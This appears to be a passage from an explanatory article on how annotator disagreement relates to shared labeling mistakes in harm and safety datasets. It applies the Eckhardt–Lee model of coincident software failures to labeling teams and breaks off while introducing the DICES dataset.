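# Annotator disagreement as a measure of how difficult harm cases are to label

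## Harm labels, separate labeling teams and shared mistakes

A harm label is a yes-or-no judgment of whether a piece of content is toxic, hateful, unsafe or in breach of a content policy. The content may be a news comment, a question to a chatbot, the chatbot's answer or an image. The people who assign these labels often disagree, but more on some items than on others. Ten readers may all call one comment hateful and split five to five over the next. If the items that readers disagree on are also the ones they get wrong, disagreement can measure how difficult each item is to label. It might also predict where a second set of labels will repeat the mistakes of the first.

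### Who assigns the labels, and what for

An annotator is a person or language model that assigns labels to items. *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) surveys research on online toxicity, where the annotators are often crowd workers hired through sites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. The definition of toxicity it adopts covers comments that are "rude, disrespectful, or otherwise likely to make someone leave a discussion". For the safety benchmark in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026), a data company supplied a core of 20 to 30 long-term annotators, who had to study the harm categories, label a trial batch and pass an exam before they began. In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), a language model, gpt-5-mini, labels each text as hateful, not hateful or not applicable.

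A labeling team is a group of annotators whose votes combine into one label per item, usually by majority. In *Aegis2.0* (2025), a dataset for training safety filters, twelve annotators produced the 86,736 labels, with at least three for each conversation. Team members can also be models. In *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026), three language models, including Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-30B, vote on whether a chatbot's answer is harmful.

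According to *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026), harm labels are mainly used as training data, as reward signals while a model trains, and as the standard in evaluations. The simplest example is training a safety classifier, a program that sorts content into safe and unsafe. Developers traditionally collect thousands of examples, label them under a written policy and train the classifier on the result, as OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains. Because the training data doesn't include the policy, the classifier can only infer it from the labels. Newer systems such as gpt-oss-safeguard take the written policy as an input, but OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better. OpenAI also tested the new model against a "golden set" of labels.

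Changing the labels changes the classifier, though not always by much. For *Paved with True Intents* (2026), people relabeled prompts from an existing safety dataset, WildGuardMix. With the same models and the same training procedure, the new labels raised the classifier's average score on held-out data from 0.800 to 0.811. (The score, F1, combines the share of harmful items that the classifier catches with the share of its alarms that are justified, and its maximum is 1.)

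Platforms also act on harm labels directly when a moderator decides whether a post stays up. Language models are taking over much of that work. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, citing the Financial Times, reports that language models replaced roughly half of Meta's human moderation requests in 2025.

If the annotators who label the training data overlook a certain kind of insult, the classifier will tend to let that insult through. If the annotators who label the test data overlook it too, the test will count the classifier's failure as a success, and nobody will have a reason to look for it.

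### Two teams, and the hope behind them

One remedy is to have a second team label the same items without seeing the first team's work. *"Garbage In, Garbage Out" Revisited* (2021) describes using multiple independent labelers as basic good practice in content analysis. The practice was uncommon in machine learning. Of the 45 papers in its sample that involved original human labeling, only 6 reported using several labelers for every item.

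The second labeling team can be kept quite separate from the first. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) studies what may legitimately influence an AI agent's actions. Its researchers labeled the dataset themselves and did not count agreement within their own team as evidence of reliability. They gave a sample to outside annotators, who saw the items and the written guide but not the original labels or one another's decisions. In other cases, people check labels that were produced automatically. *ShieldCLIP* (2026) relies on automatic safety labels for its training data, and 20 people judged 1,000 of its image-and-caption pairs afresh as a check, with three people judging each pair. Meta announced the reverse arrangement in January 2025, with language models giving a "second opinion" on some content, as Bernard (2025) reports in *Researchers Explore the Use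 of LLMs for Content Moderation*.

In all these cases, the hope is that the two teams will not make the same mistakes. If their mistakes are independent, two teams that each mislabel one item in ten will both mislabel only one in a hundred. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, make the same calculation for AI safety techniques in general. If ten safeguards each have a 10 percent chance of failing and their failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If they always fail together, the chance is still 10 percent, the same as with one safeguard, so the other nine add no protection.

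*Deep Active Re-Labeling* (2026) argues that when each label has a 10 percent chance of being wrong, the chance that an item is still mislabeled is close to zero by the third attempt. It also treats repeated labels from one expert as equivalent to labels from a pool of annotators. This is a strong assumption, because an expert who misreads a joke once will probably misread it again.

Two teams that never communicate can still make many of the same mistakes. In an invented example, both teams label the same 100 harmful comments. Ninety are open threats of violence, which neither team misses. Ten are veiled insults, such as a compliment to a colleague on how well she speaks for someone of her background. Most readers take such remarks at face value, and each team misses eight of the ten on average, which gives it an overall error rate of 8 percent. Since each team has an 80 percent chance of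 missing any given veiled insult, both teams will miss about 6.4 of the ten. That is ten times the 0.64 comments expected from multiplying the two overall error rates.

The two teams worked separately, and on any one insult, the first team's answer did not help predict the second team's. They share mistakes because they labeled the same hard items. A supervisor who compares their work will find little wrong, because the labels differ on only about three comments and the six that both teams wrongly labeled harmless look like agreement.

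*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) divides labeling error into parts that come from the item, from the annotator's lasting habits, and from passing circumstances such as fatigue. A second team brings different habits and circumstances but labels the same items, so whatever makes an item easy to misread can mislead both teams.

### Repeated labels, vote share and disagreement rate

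Finding out which items are hard requires labeling each one more than once. Repeated labeling is also an established way to clean up noisy data. *A Survey on Data Collection for Machine Learning* (2018) credits Sheng and colleagues with showing that, when labels are noisy, labeling more items eventually stops improving a model's accuracy, but adding labels to items already labeled can still help.

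Developers usually then keep the majority's answer and discard the vote count, but some keep a record of the disagreement. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a safety filter with a third label, "controversial", which its developers gave to training items on which strict and lenient versions of the model disagreed. Zhang and colleagues go further and question whether a comment must have a single correct toxicity label. The proportion of annotators who call it toxic may describe it better.

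The vote share of an item x, written v(x), is the proportion of a population of annotators who would call x harmful. Nobody can ask the whole population, so the collected votes give only an estimate. If three annotators in ten call a comment harmful, the estimated vote share is 0.3, but another ten annotators might well have produced 0.2 or 0.5. A few datasets have far more votes per item, which reduces the uncertainty.

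The disagreement rate, d, is the probability that two annotators, or two teams, give the same item different labels. For annotators it follows from the vote share. Two annotators picked at random disagree over item x when one votes yes and the other no, which happens with probability

2 × v(x) × (1 − v(x)).

This value peaks at 0.5 when the vote share is 0.5. It falls to 0.18 at a vote share of 0.1 or 0.9, and to 0 at a vote share of 0 or 1. The dataset's disagreement rate is the average of this value over all items.

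Annotators can split on a case without any of them having made a mistake. *Modeling Subjectivity (by Mimicking Annotator Annotation) in Toxic Comment Identification* (Dutta, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a sarcastic comment that congratulates an opponent on "another great 'zinger'". One annotator may reasonably read it as harassment and another as sardonic but not rude. Oesterling and colleagues distinguish three reasons why annotators disagree about safety. They may misunderstand the task or carry it out badly, the policy may be vague (does a ban on offensive language cover quoting it in a lesson?), or they may hold different values. The vote share doesn't distinguish between these reasons. A large majority can also be wrong. Most readers would label the veiled insults in the invented example harmless, so a majority vote would produce the wrong label.

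### What the agreement statistics measure

Papers on labeled data usually sum up disagreement in a single number. The simplest is percentage agreement (1 − d), the share of items that two annotators label the same way. It can make annotators look more reliable than they are. If 95 percent of comments are harmless, two people who label nearly everything "harmless" will agree nearly all the time.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this when two annotators label the same items. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures, gives the formula:

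κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here Pₒ is the two annotators' observed agreement, and Pₑ is the agreement expected if each assigned labels at random but used each label as often as they actually did. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance.

Correcting for chance can lower an agreement score drastically. In *BAIT* (2026), a benchmark about cognitive bias in news rather than harm, two annotators looked for appeals to the bandwagon effect in 50 articles and agreed on 45, or 90 percent. One marked the effect in only three articles and the other in four, and the counts imply that they marked only one article in common. At those rates, chance alone would produce 87 percent agreement, so kappa is 0.23.

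Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to larger groups. It averages the agreement over all pairs of votes on each item and calculates chance agreement from the overall proportion of each label. Every item needs the same number of votes, but *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) notes that different annotators can vote on different items. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It allows missing votes, and on a graded scale it can give small disagreements less weight than large ones.

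All three statistics give odd results when one label dominates. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had language models judge the same chatbot answers in six languages. On one set of questions, a model's verdicts on whether the chatbot had refused to answer matched across languages 99.89 percent of the time, yet alpha was 0.00 because there were almost no refusals. The paper sensibly reports both figures for this reason.

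Annotators can agree and still be wrong. James warns that high agreement can come from oversimplified or biased guidelines. Discussion can also raise agreement. The three experts behind *ReasoningShield* (2025) labeled 50 practice samples separately, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.71, then discussed their differences until kappa reached 0.80. The discussion gave them a shared reading of the manual, so they would also share any mistake in that reading.

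Two groups of annotators can each be internally consistent and still not be interchangeable. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) compares two panels that rated summaries, with reliabilities of 0.79 and 0.83. An automated judge looked strongly validated against one panel and uncorrelated with the other. Few evaluation datasets allow this check, because few include labels from two identifiable groups of annotators on the same items.

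Comparing two teams' labels also misses the mistakes they share. In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs*, the language model's labels matched the human ones on 86.4 percent of the original items. If each of the remaining 13.6 percent has one correct label, then the people, the model or both mislabeled it. Any items that the people and the model mislabeled in the same way are among the 86.4 percent, and the comparison can't identify them.

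The disagreement rate alone also doesn't show how disagreement is distributed across items. Suppose two datasets both have d = 0.18. In the first, every item has a vote share of 0.1, and the lone dissenters are careless. In the second, annotators split evenly on 36 percent of the items and agree unanimously on the rest. Only the second dataset has some items that are harder to label than others.

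How much does difficulty vary from one harm case to another, and given that variation, how often will two labeling teams that work separately make the same mistake? The second question also arises in software, where Eckhardt and Lee modeled in 1985 why separately written versions of a program fail on the same inputs. Their model starts from a difficulty function, which gives the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on a given input. No published study appears to have fitted this model to harm labels, so any answer has to come from calculations on votes and error rates that researchers published for other purposes.

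## The Eckhardt–Lee model: why independent work fails together

Engineers have long protected hardware by installing spares. If one pump wears out, another takes over, and the two are unlikely to wear out at the same time. Spare copies of a program don't protect against its mistakes, because every copy contains the same ones. In the 1970s computer scientists therefore proposed N-version programming, in which N teams each write a program from the same specification without talking to each other, and the system uses the majority's output. The Airbus A310's flap controls ran two separately written programs and disconnected if the outputs differed by too much.

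Engineers estimated the reliability of hardware with spares by multiplying failure rates. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked out when this multiplication is correct for software. Their argument applies equally to annotation, with annotators or labeling teams in place of programs and items to label in place of inputs.

### The difficulty function

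A finished program either works or fails on a given input x, and it does the same thing every time. How often it fails in practice depends on the usage distribution, meaning how often each kind of input occurs. For example, a program that fails on half of all possible inputs is perfectly reliable if none of those inputs occurs.

The model covers everyone who might have written the program. This population can be real, or it can be imagined by supposing that the same project ran thousands of times. The difficulty function θ(x), which Eckhardt and Lee called the "intensity of coincident errors", is the proportion of this population whose programs fail on input x. The mean error rate p is the average of θ(x) over the inputs that occur in use, which is the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on a randomly chosen input.

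Commissioning two versions is then the same as drawing two programs at random from the population, with the first draw having no influence on the second. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, remark that even advocates of the method might consider this degree of independence an unattainable ideal. The versions in the model still fail together under this generous assumption.

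### Why the failure rates don't multiply

Suppose the input x is known. The two draws are independent, so the chance that both programs fail on x is θ(x) × θ(x), or θ(x)². For a random input, the chance that both fail is the average of θ(x)² over the inputs in use. The variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average. Applied to θ, this gives

P(both fail) = p² + Var(θ).

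The term p² is the independence prediction, and Var(θ) measures how much difficulty varies across inputs. Because a variance is never negative, the independence prediction is never too high. It is correct only when Var(θ) is zero, meaning θ(x) is the same for every input that occurs in use.

Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with coins. Two similar coins each have a 0.4 chance of landing tails under one condition and a 0.6 chance under another. If the conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time. The chance of two tails is 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26, whereas multiplying the overall rates gives 0.25. The extra 0.01 is the variance in the chance of tails across conditions. It arises because the coins share a condition that varies, even though neither coin affects the other.

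The same formula gives the chance that the second program fails once the first has failed:

P(second fails, given that the first failed) = p + Var(θ)/p.

A failure is evidence that the input was a hard one, and hard inputs are where the other program is likely to fail too.

With realistic software the effect can be much larger than with the coins, because most inputs are easy and a few are very hard. Littlewood and colleagues give a made-up example with five possible inputs:

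| Input | How often it occurs | θ(x) |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.99 | 0 |
| x₂ | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| x₃ | 0.004 | 0.6 |
| x₄ | 0.0045 | 0.7 |
| x₅ | 0.0005 | 0.3 |

The mean error rate is 0.0058, so if two programs failed independently, the chance that both would fail on the same input would be about 0.00003. The actual chance is 0.0037, roughly 110 times higher. If one program fails on an input, the chance that the other also fails is 64 percent.

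The invented example of the 100 harmful comments has the same structure. There, θ is 0 for the ninety open threats and 0.8 for the ten veiled insults, so p² is 0.0064 and Var(θ) is 0.0576. They add up to 0.064, which is the 6.4 comments out of 100 that both teams miss.

For a given mean error rate p, coincident errors are most common when every input makes either all programs fail (θ = 1) or none (θ = 0). Both programs then fail whenever one does, so P(both fail) equals p. In general, P(both fail) lies between p² and p, depending on how much difficulty varies across inputs. Eckhardt and Lee point out that independence depends on whether θ(x) varies, not on how large it is. Even very reliable programs are dependent if θ(x) is small everywhere but still varies, while unreliable programs are independent if θ(x) is constant.

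The formula describes averages over many possible pairs of programs. Two particular programs may fail on entirely different inputs, even if inputs vary widely in difficulty for the population they came from. One such pair is weak evidence about the population, just as two heads in two tosses are weak evidence about a coin.

### Majority votes

With an odd number N of versions and a majority vote, the system fails on an input when at least (N + 1)/2 versions fail. On an input of difficulty θ, this happens with probability

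h(θ; N) = Σ C(N, k) θᵏ (1 − θ)ᴺ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from (N + 1)/2 to N,

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k versions out of N. For three versions it simplifies to 3θ² − 2θ³. The system's failure rate is the average of h(θ; N) over the inputs in use.

Voting helps on inputs that most programmers get right and hurts on inputs that most get wrong. At θ = 0.1, a vote of three fails with probability 0.028. At θ = 0.6, it fails with probability 0.648, compared with 0.6 for a single program, and a vote of 21 fails with probability of about 0.83. As the number of versions grows, the probability that the vote fails approaches 0 where θ is below 0.5 and 1 where θ is above 0.5, and stays at 0.5 where θ is exactly 0.5. The failure rate of a very large vote is therefore the share of inputs with θ above 0.5 plus half the share at exactly 0.5, and adding more versions cannot lower it further.

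Adding versions can even raise the failure rate. In one case that Eckhardt and Lee constructed, the failure rate falls until there are seven versions and then rises. In another, all programs are correct except on a small set of inputs where θ is 0.6, and every added version makes the system less reliable.

If failures were independent, voting would help whenever p was below 0.5. When difficulty varies, p below 0.5 doesn't guarantee that voting helps. A vote of three lowers the failure probability by 0.048 on an easier input with θ = 0.4 and raises it by the same amount on a harder input with θ = 0.6. This symmetry around 0.5 holds for any odd N above 1. Eckhardt and Lee used it to prove that voting does no harm on average if inputs a given distance above 0.5 are never more common than inputs the same distance below it. The simplest case is when θ never exceeds 0.5. Voting can also help in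 some cases that violate this condition.

Even when voting helps, assuming independence can greatly overstate how much. In Eckhardt and Lee's main numerical example, no program fails on about 99 percent of inputs. On the rest, θ runs from 0.01 to 0.10, so even the hardest inputs cause only one program in ten to fail. The mean error rate is 2 × 10⁻⁴. If failures were independent, five versions would bring the system's failure rate below 10⁻⁹, but under the model it takes seventeen. With five versions, the model's failure rate falls by a factor of about a hundred, while independence predicts a factor of more than a hundred thousand.

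Eckhardt and Lee invented these difficulty distributions because nobody had measured one. They thought a constant θ was unlikely in most applications, but finding out how much difficulty varied would take experiments.

### Drawing from two different populations

The model assumes that both versions come from the same population. In 1989 Littlewood and Miller generalized it to cover projects that force their teams to work differently, for example with different programming languages or testing methods. As Littlewood and colleagues explain, each method A and B then has its own difficulty function, and the chance that both versions fail is

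P(both fail) = pA × pB + Cov(θA, θB).

The covariance is the average of θA(x) × θB(x) minus the product of the two mean error rates. It is positive when inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other. Unlike a variance, it can be negative, since inputs that are hard for one method may be easy for the other.

Suppose half of a program's inputs involve geometry and half involve dates. Mathematicians' programs fail on 2 percent of the date inputs and never on geometry, while accountants' programs fail on 2 percent of the geometry inputs and never on dates. Each group has a mean error rate of 1 percent, so if errors were independent, a mathematician's program and an accountant's program would both fail on one input in 10,000. Instead, they never fail on the same input. The covariance between the two groups' error rates is −0.0001, which exactly offsets the predicted rate of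 0.0001.

Real cases this neat are hard to find. Littlewood and colleagues report a positive correlation between difficulty functions in data from human programmers. They also mention a negative correlation from an experiment with artificially seeded errors, which they call rather contrived. They see no way to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real application.

Mixing methods has a more dependable benefit. Because (θA − θB)² can't be negative, a mixed pair fails together no more often than the average of a pair from A alone and a pair from B alone. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* (Popov and Littlewood, 2004) therefore describes the Eckhardt–Lee result as the worst case. But if one method is much worse than the other, two versions from the better method may beat a mixed pair.

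Popov and Littlewood also extended the model to programs that improve through testing. If testers catch every failure they trigger and fix it perfectly, θ(x) cannot rise at any input, but the spread of difficulty can grow or shrink. Popov and Littlewood expect some kinds of testing to improve each version while making the versions more alike. Their example is back-to-back testing, where programmers run two versions on the same inputs and investigate any differences. Similarly, two labeling teams that meet to settle their disagreements can correct only the mistakes they don't share.

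### Twenty-seven programmers and a million tests

Knight and Leveson ran the best-known test of independence in 1984 and reported it in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had students at two American universities write 27 versions of a missile-defense program that decides from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the project, and they worked from a specification that an earlier experiment had helped to debug. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before it counted as finished. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a "gold" program that had been through several million tests.

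Individually, the versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on 9,656 inputs, just under 1 percent. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two inputs on which eight versions failed. If the versions had failed independently at their individual rates, about 126 inputs would be expected to cause multiple failures. The difference is about 100 standard deviations, so chance can't explain it.

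The published counts can also be used to estimate the quantities in the Eckhardt–Lee formula directly, which Knight and Leveson did not attempt. Averaged over all 351 pairs, two versions failed on the same input about 13 times per million tests. If failures were independent, the average would be 0.36 per million, the product of the two versions' failure rates averaged over the same pairs. Coincident errors were therefore about 36 times as common as independence predicts, and the Var(θ) term accounts for almost all of them.

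Some of the shared mistakes are easy to understand. To check whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can treat one point as the corner of an angle and measure the angle between the other two. The points are in line if the angle is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. One of the resulting programs failed 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the computer rounds its numbers. About half the faults involved two or more programs.

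Shared teaching doesn't seem to explain the common faults, since every one in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities. The students also gave surprisingly similar answers about which parts of the problem were hardest. This fits the idea that difficulty belongs partly to the problem, but Knight and Leveson also suggest that unusual mistakes may be easier to catch in testing, leaving the common ones behind.

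### The same experiment with coding agents

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. They used the original specification and varied the agent software, the underlying model and the programming language. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 entry tests, and 27 of those programs then passed a million random tests without a failure.

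The failures that did occur overlapped heavily. Two conditions in the specification caused most of them. Both require the program to find the smallest circle that contains three points, but many agents computed the circle that passes through all three, which is much too large when the points form a long, flat triangle. The mistake appeared in all three programming languages.

The figures below compare the two experiments. An asterisk marks those calculated from the published counts; the rest are the researchers' own.

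| | Students | Coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Versions tested | 27 | 48 |
| Inputs on which two or more versions failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Independence prediction for that number | 126* | 115 |
| Failures per million tests, average single version | 702* | 387 |
| Failures per million tests, average majority vote of three | 37* | 131 |
| Independence prediction for the vote of three | 1.1* | 0.3* |

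In the second and third rows, the observed number of shared failures is 3.7 times the prediction for the agents and 10 times for the students, which makes the agents look closer to independent. But this measure counts an input once whether two versions fail on it or sixteen. Ron and colleagues found that 21 agent-written programs failed at least once, and that 121 of the 210 pairs among them failed on exactly the same inputs. This is possible only if sixteen of the programs have identical failure records.

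The average agent-written program failed about half as often as the average student's, yet a vote of three agents' programs failed more than three times as often as a vote of three students' programs. Voting cut the students' failures by a factor of about 19 and the agents' by a factor of 3. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different random inputs and different reference programs. Ron and colleagues stress that the agents' improvement is real, and 68 percent of their three-program votes never failed, but the improvement is far smaller than independence predicts.

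### Thousands of versions, and a flat difficulty function

With 27 or 48 versions, an estimate of θ(x) for a single input is still crude. *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (van der Meulen, 2008) drew on a much larger supply, more than 2.5 million programs written for about 1,500 problems on the Online Judge, a website where programmers submit solutions to set problems and receive an automatic verdict. Van der Meulen analyzed more than sixty of the problems and counted only each programmer's first attempt, because later attempts tend to repeat the same faults. Most problems had 2,500 or 10,000 test inputs.

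Failures were close to independent among unreliable programs, but not among reliable ones. Pairing two reliable programs, so that the pair failed only when both did, lowered the failure rate by a factor of about 100 on average. That is a large gain, but if two programs each fail once in 10,000 runs and their failures are independent, pairing them lowers the rate by a factor of 10,000.

Part of this difference is arithmetic. P(both fail) can't exceed p, so coincident errors can be at most 1/p times as common as the p² that independence predicts. That limit is 10,000 for programs that fail once in 10,000 runs and 5 for programs that fail one time in five. Annotators make mistakes far more often than finished software does. If annotators get one item in ten wrong, coincident errors can be at most ten times as common as predicted, however much the items vary in difficulty.

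Difficulty doesn't always vary much between inputs. A 2004 article that forms part of the thesis estimated a difficulty function directly, from over six thousand programs written to a single, relatively simple specification. Many of the programs had identical failure records, usually because the programmers had made the same mistake. Still, the difficulty function was fairly flat, and the expected gain from using two programs was close to what independence predicts. So the independence prediction can hold approximately even when programs share mistakes, as long as the mistakes, taken together, don't fall on some inputs much more than on others.

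### Does it help to mix models?

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of tasks. Twelve language models, most of them small or already dated, wrote programs for 224 contest problems in five programming languages. The researchers discarded programs that failed basic tests and checked whether the rest failed on the same inputs.

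On ordinary inputs, 65.9 percent of program pairs shared significantly more failures than expected if the programs failed independently. On edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, 71.8 percent did. Majority votes of three or five programs achieved only 43 to 44 percent of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed.

Votes were even less useful when all the programs came from one model. Votes of three then achieved 27 percent of the possible improvement, compared with 44 percent for mixed models. Changing the programming language made a smaller difference, and changing the prompt made hardly any. This is roughly what Littlewood and Miller's version of the model predicts if somewhat different inputs are hard for different models. But even the best pairing of models was less reliable, at 0.97, than the stronger of the two alone, at 0.98.

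Nogueira and colleagues list as a limitation that their independence prediction treats all tests as equally hard. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, the prediction should do this, because equal difficulty is what independence means for randomly drawn programs. Nogueira and colleagues also inspected about 650 faulty programs by hand. In one task, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most of the patterns came from the same wrong approach. Programs can therefore share a misunderstanding even when their failures overlap little, and that misunderstanding might produce much more overlap on a different set of inputs.

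### What software had and harm labels lack

Estimating θ(x) requires many programs written to the same specification and a way to tell which of them failed. Commercial software projects have too few programs and no adequate way to identify the failures, and Littlewood and colleagues doubted that anyone could estimate θ(x) for a new project. The experiments succeeded because students, contest entrants and coding agents supplied dozens or thousands of versions.

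Most harm-label datasets have only a few votes per item, too few for a good estimate of θ(x), even though a vote on a comment costs much less than writing a program. People are also less consistent than programs, so for labels θ(x) has to average over occasions as well as over people.

The lack of an oracle is a more serious difficulty. In software testing, an oracle is a source of correct answers, like Knight and Leveson's gold program. They acknowledged that all 28 programs, including the gold one, might share an unnoticed fault, but they thought this very unlikely and pointed out that it would only strengthen their conclusion.

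An oracle can also settle questions that the specification leaves open. In the experiment by Ron and colleagues, two of the conditions were ambiguous about how to measure an angle. The reference program used one reading, and some programs that used the other were counted as failures in borderline cases. Such cases are a small part of the total in a missile-defense program. A policy against hateful or harassing content leaves much more to interpretation, and there is no reference program to run, so someone has to choose a reference label for each item before any vote can count as a mistake. A different choice gives a different difficulty function.

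## Which votes are mistakes: choosing a reference label

A reference label is the label a researcher treats as correct when counting errors, whatever its source. If an item's reference label is "harmless", every "harmful" vote is a mistake, so the item's difficulty θ(x) equals its share of "harmful" votes, v(x). If the reference label is "harmful", every "harmless" vote is a mistake, so θ(x) = 1 − v(x). For example, a comment that 30 percent of annotators call harmful has a difficulty of 0.3 if its reference label is "harmless" and 0.7 if it is "harmful".

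Two randomly chosen annotators disagree about an item with probability 2θ(x)(1 − θ(x)), which has the same value for θ and 1 − θ. Votes alone therefore can't show whether 30 or 70 percent of annotators got an item wrong. An item that everyone gets wrong produces no disagreement, just like an item that everyone gets right.

### From disagreement to coincident errors

Disagreement becomes much more informative once the error rates are known. Suppose annotators A and B give yes-or-no labels to the same items, with error rates pA and pB. On each item, both are right, both are wrong, or exactly one is wrong. They disagree only when exactly one is wrong, because with two possible labels, two wrong answers must be the same answer. Adding the two error rates counts each of those items once and each item that both get wrong twice:

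pA + pB = d + 2 × P(both wrong).

Rearranging gives

P(both wrong) = (pA + pB − d) / 2,

which becomes p − d/2 when the error rates are equal. The relation isn't new. *The logic of NTQR evaluations of noisy AI agents* (2023) notes that Platanios and colleagues had written the agreement rate of two classifiers in terms of their separate and joint error rates. It doesn't assume that errors are independent, and it holds for two labeling teams as well as for two annotators.

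If two teams' error rates stay fixed, less disagreement between them means they share more mistakes. Suppose each team mislabels 10 percent of items. If their labels differ on 18 percent of items, both are wrong on 1 percent, as expected if their errors are independent. If their labels differ on 10 percent, both are wrong on 5 percent. If their labels never differ, they make all the same mistakes. A supervisor who sees the disagreement rate fall can't tell from that alone whether the teams are making fewer mistakes or sharing more of them. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, raise the same problem for language models that check one another's work.

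For annotators drawn from one population, the Eckhardt–Lee formula gives the same quantity as p² + Var(θ). Setting the two expressions equal gives

Var(θ) = p(1 − p) − d/2.

So the spread of difficulty depends on just two averages, the disagreement rate and the mean error rate. Votes alone are enough to calculate the disagreement rate, but the mean error rate also requires reference labels.

### Why kappa doesn't measure shared errors

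The two invented datasets with a disagreement rate of 0.18 show how much the error rate matters. In the first, every item now has θ = 0.1. In the second, annotators are unanimous and correct on 64 percent of the items and split evenly on the other 36 percent. Half the items in each dataset are harmful, and so are half the evenly split items in the second.

| | Every item has θ = 0.1 | 64% of items have θ = 0, 36% have θ = 0.5 |
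|---|---|---|
| Disagreement rate | 18% | 18% |
| Mean error rate | 10% | 18% |
| Independence prediction | 1% | 3.2% |
| Both annotators wrong | 1% | 9% |
| Correlation between errors | 0 | 0.39 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Coincident errors are nine times as common in the second dataset, although the disagreement rate is the same. Part of the difference comes from the higher error rate, and the rest from the spread of difficulty, which makes coincident errors 2.8 times as common as they would be if errors were independent.

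Kappa is also the same in both datasets, because annotators in each use each label half the time. Chance agreement is therefore 0.5, and kappa is (0.82 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.64. In the first dataset, annotators agree well above chance because they are labeling the same items and are usually right. Their errors are independent, so we can't infer from a kappa of 0.64 that annotators share their mistakes.

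Kappa can also change when the error rate stays the same. If every item in the first dataset were harmless, annotators would still each make independent mistakes on 10 percent of items and disagree on 18 percent. But they would call 90 percent of items harmless, which raises chance agreement to 0.82 and lowers kappa to 0.

Measuring how far errors go together requires the correlation between the errors themselves. Gorbett and colleagues give the general formula, in which ρ is this correlation:

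P(both wrong) = pA × pB + ρ × √(pA(1 − pA)) × √(pB(1 − pB)).

The first term is the value predicted under independence. When both annotators come from the same population, the second term is Var(θ), so the correlation is Var(θ) divided by p(1 − p). This correlation is 0 for the first dataset and 0.39 for the second.

Research on combining classifiers has long treated these measures as distinct. In *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles*, Kuncheva and Whitaker (2003) compared ten statistics, including disagreement, correlation, interrater agreement and "double fault", the share of items that both classifiers get wrong. They calculated all ten from records of which answers were correct. Most annotation papers calculate kappa from the labels themselves, so it doesn't require reference labels, but it also can't show whether annotators make the same mistakes.

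### Using the majority vote

The easiest reference label to get is the majority's answer, because it requires no data beyond the votes. The minority's votes then count as mistakes, so their share, θ(x), is the smaller of v(x) and 1 − v(x) and cannot exceed 0.5.

This makes the majority vote a poor reference for testing whether voting works. Eckhardt and Lee proved that voting does no harm on average when θ never exceeds 0.5. A researcher who takes the majority vote as correct guarantees that condition whatever the data, so voting will look helpful even if most annotators misunderstood half the items.

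In the invented example of the 100 comments, a majority vote of many labeling teams would make "harmless" the reference label for all ten veiled insults, and the teams that recognized the insults would be counted as wrong.

| | Correct labels as reference | Majority vote as reference |
|---|---|---|
| θ for each veiled insult | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Disagreement rate | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| Mean error rate | 8% | 2% |
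| Both teams wrong | 6.4% | 0.4% |

The teams' labels are the same in both columns. Changing the reference label cuts the apparent number of coincident errors by a factor of 16.

The majority vote is still useful because it gives a lower limit on the rate of coincident errors. Using it as the reference label for every item gives the lowest mean error rate possible for the same votes. The disagreement rate doesn't depend on the reference label, so by the formula p − d/2, every percentage point that a different reference adds to the mean error rate also adds a percentage point to the rate of coincident errors. The limit is still subject to the uncertainty that comes from having only a few votes per item.

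### Experts and the crowd

A reference label from outside the group of annotators avoids this circularity. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) introduced a dataset called DICES. One part, DICES-350, has expert labels and more than a hundred crowd votes for each of 350 conversations with a chatbot, so the two can be compared directly.

The conversations have at most five turns, and the people who wrote the user's side tried to provoke the chatbot into an unsafe answer. Annotators judged only the chatbot's last reply. They answered 16 questions about harmful content, bias, misinformation, political statements and breaches of policy, and a "yes" to any question made the overall label "unsafe".

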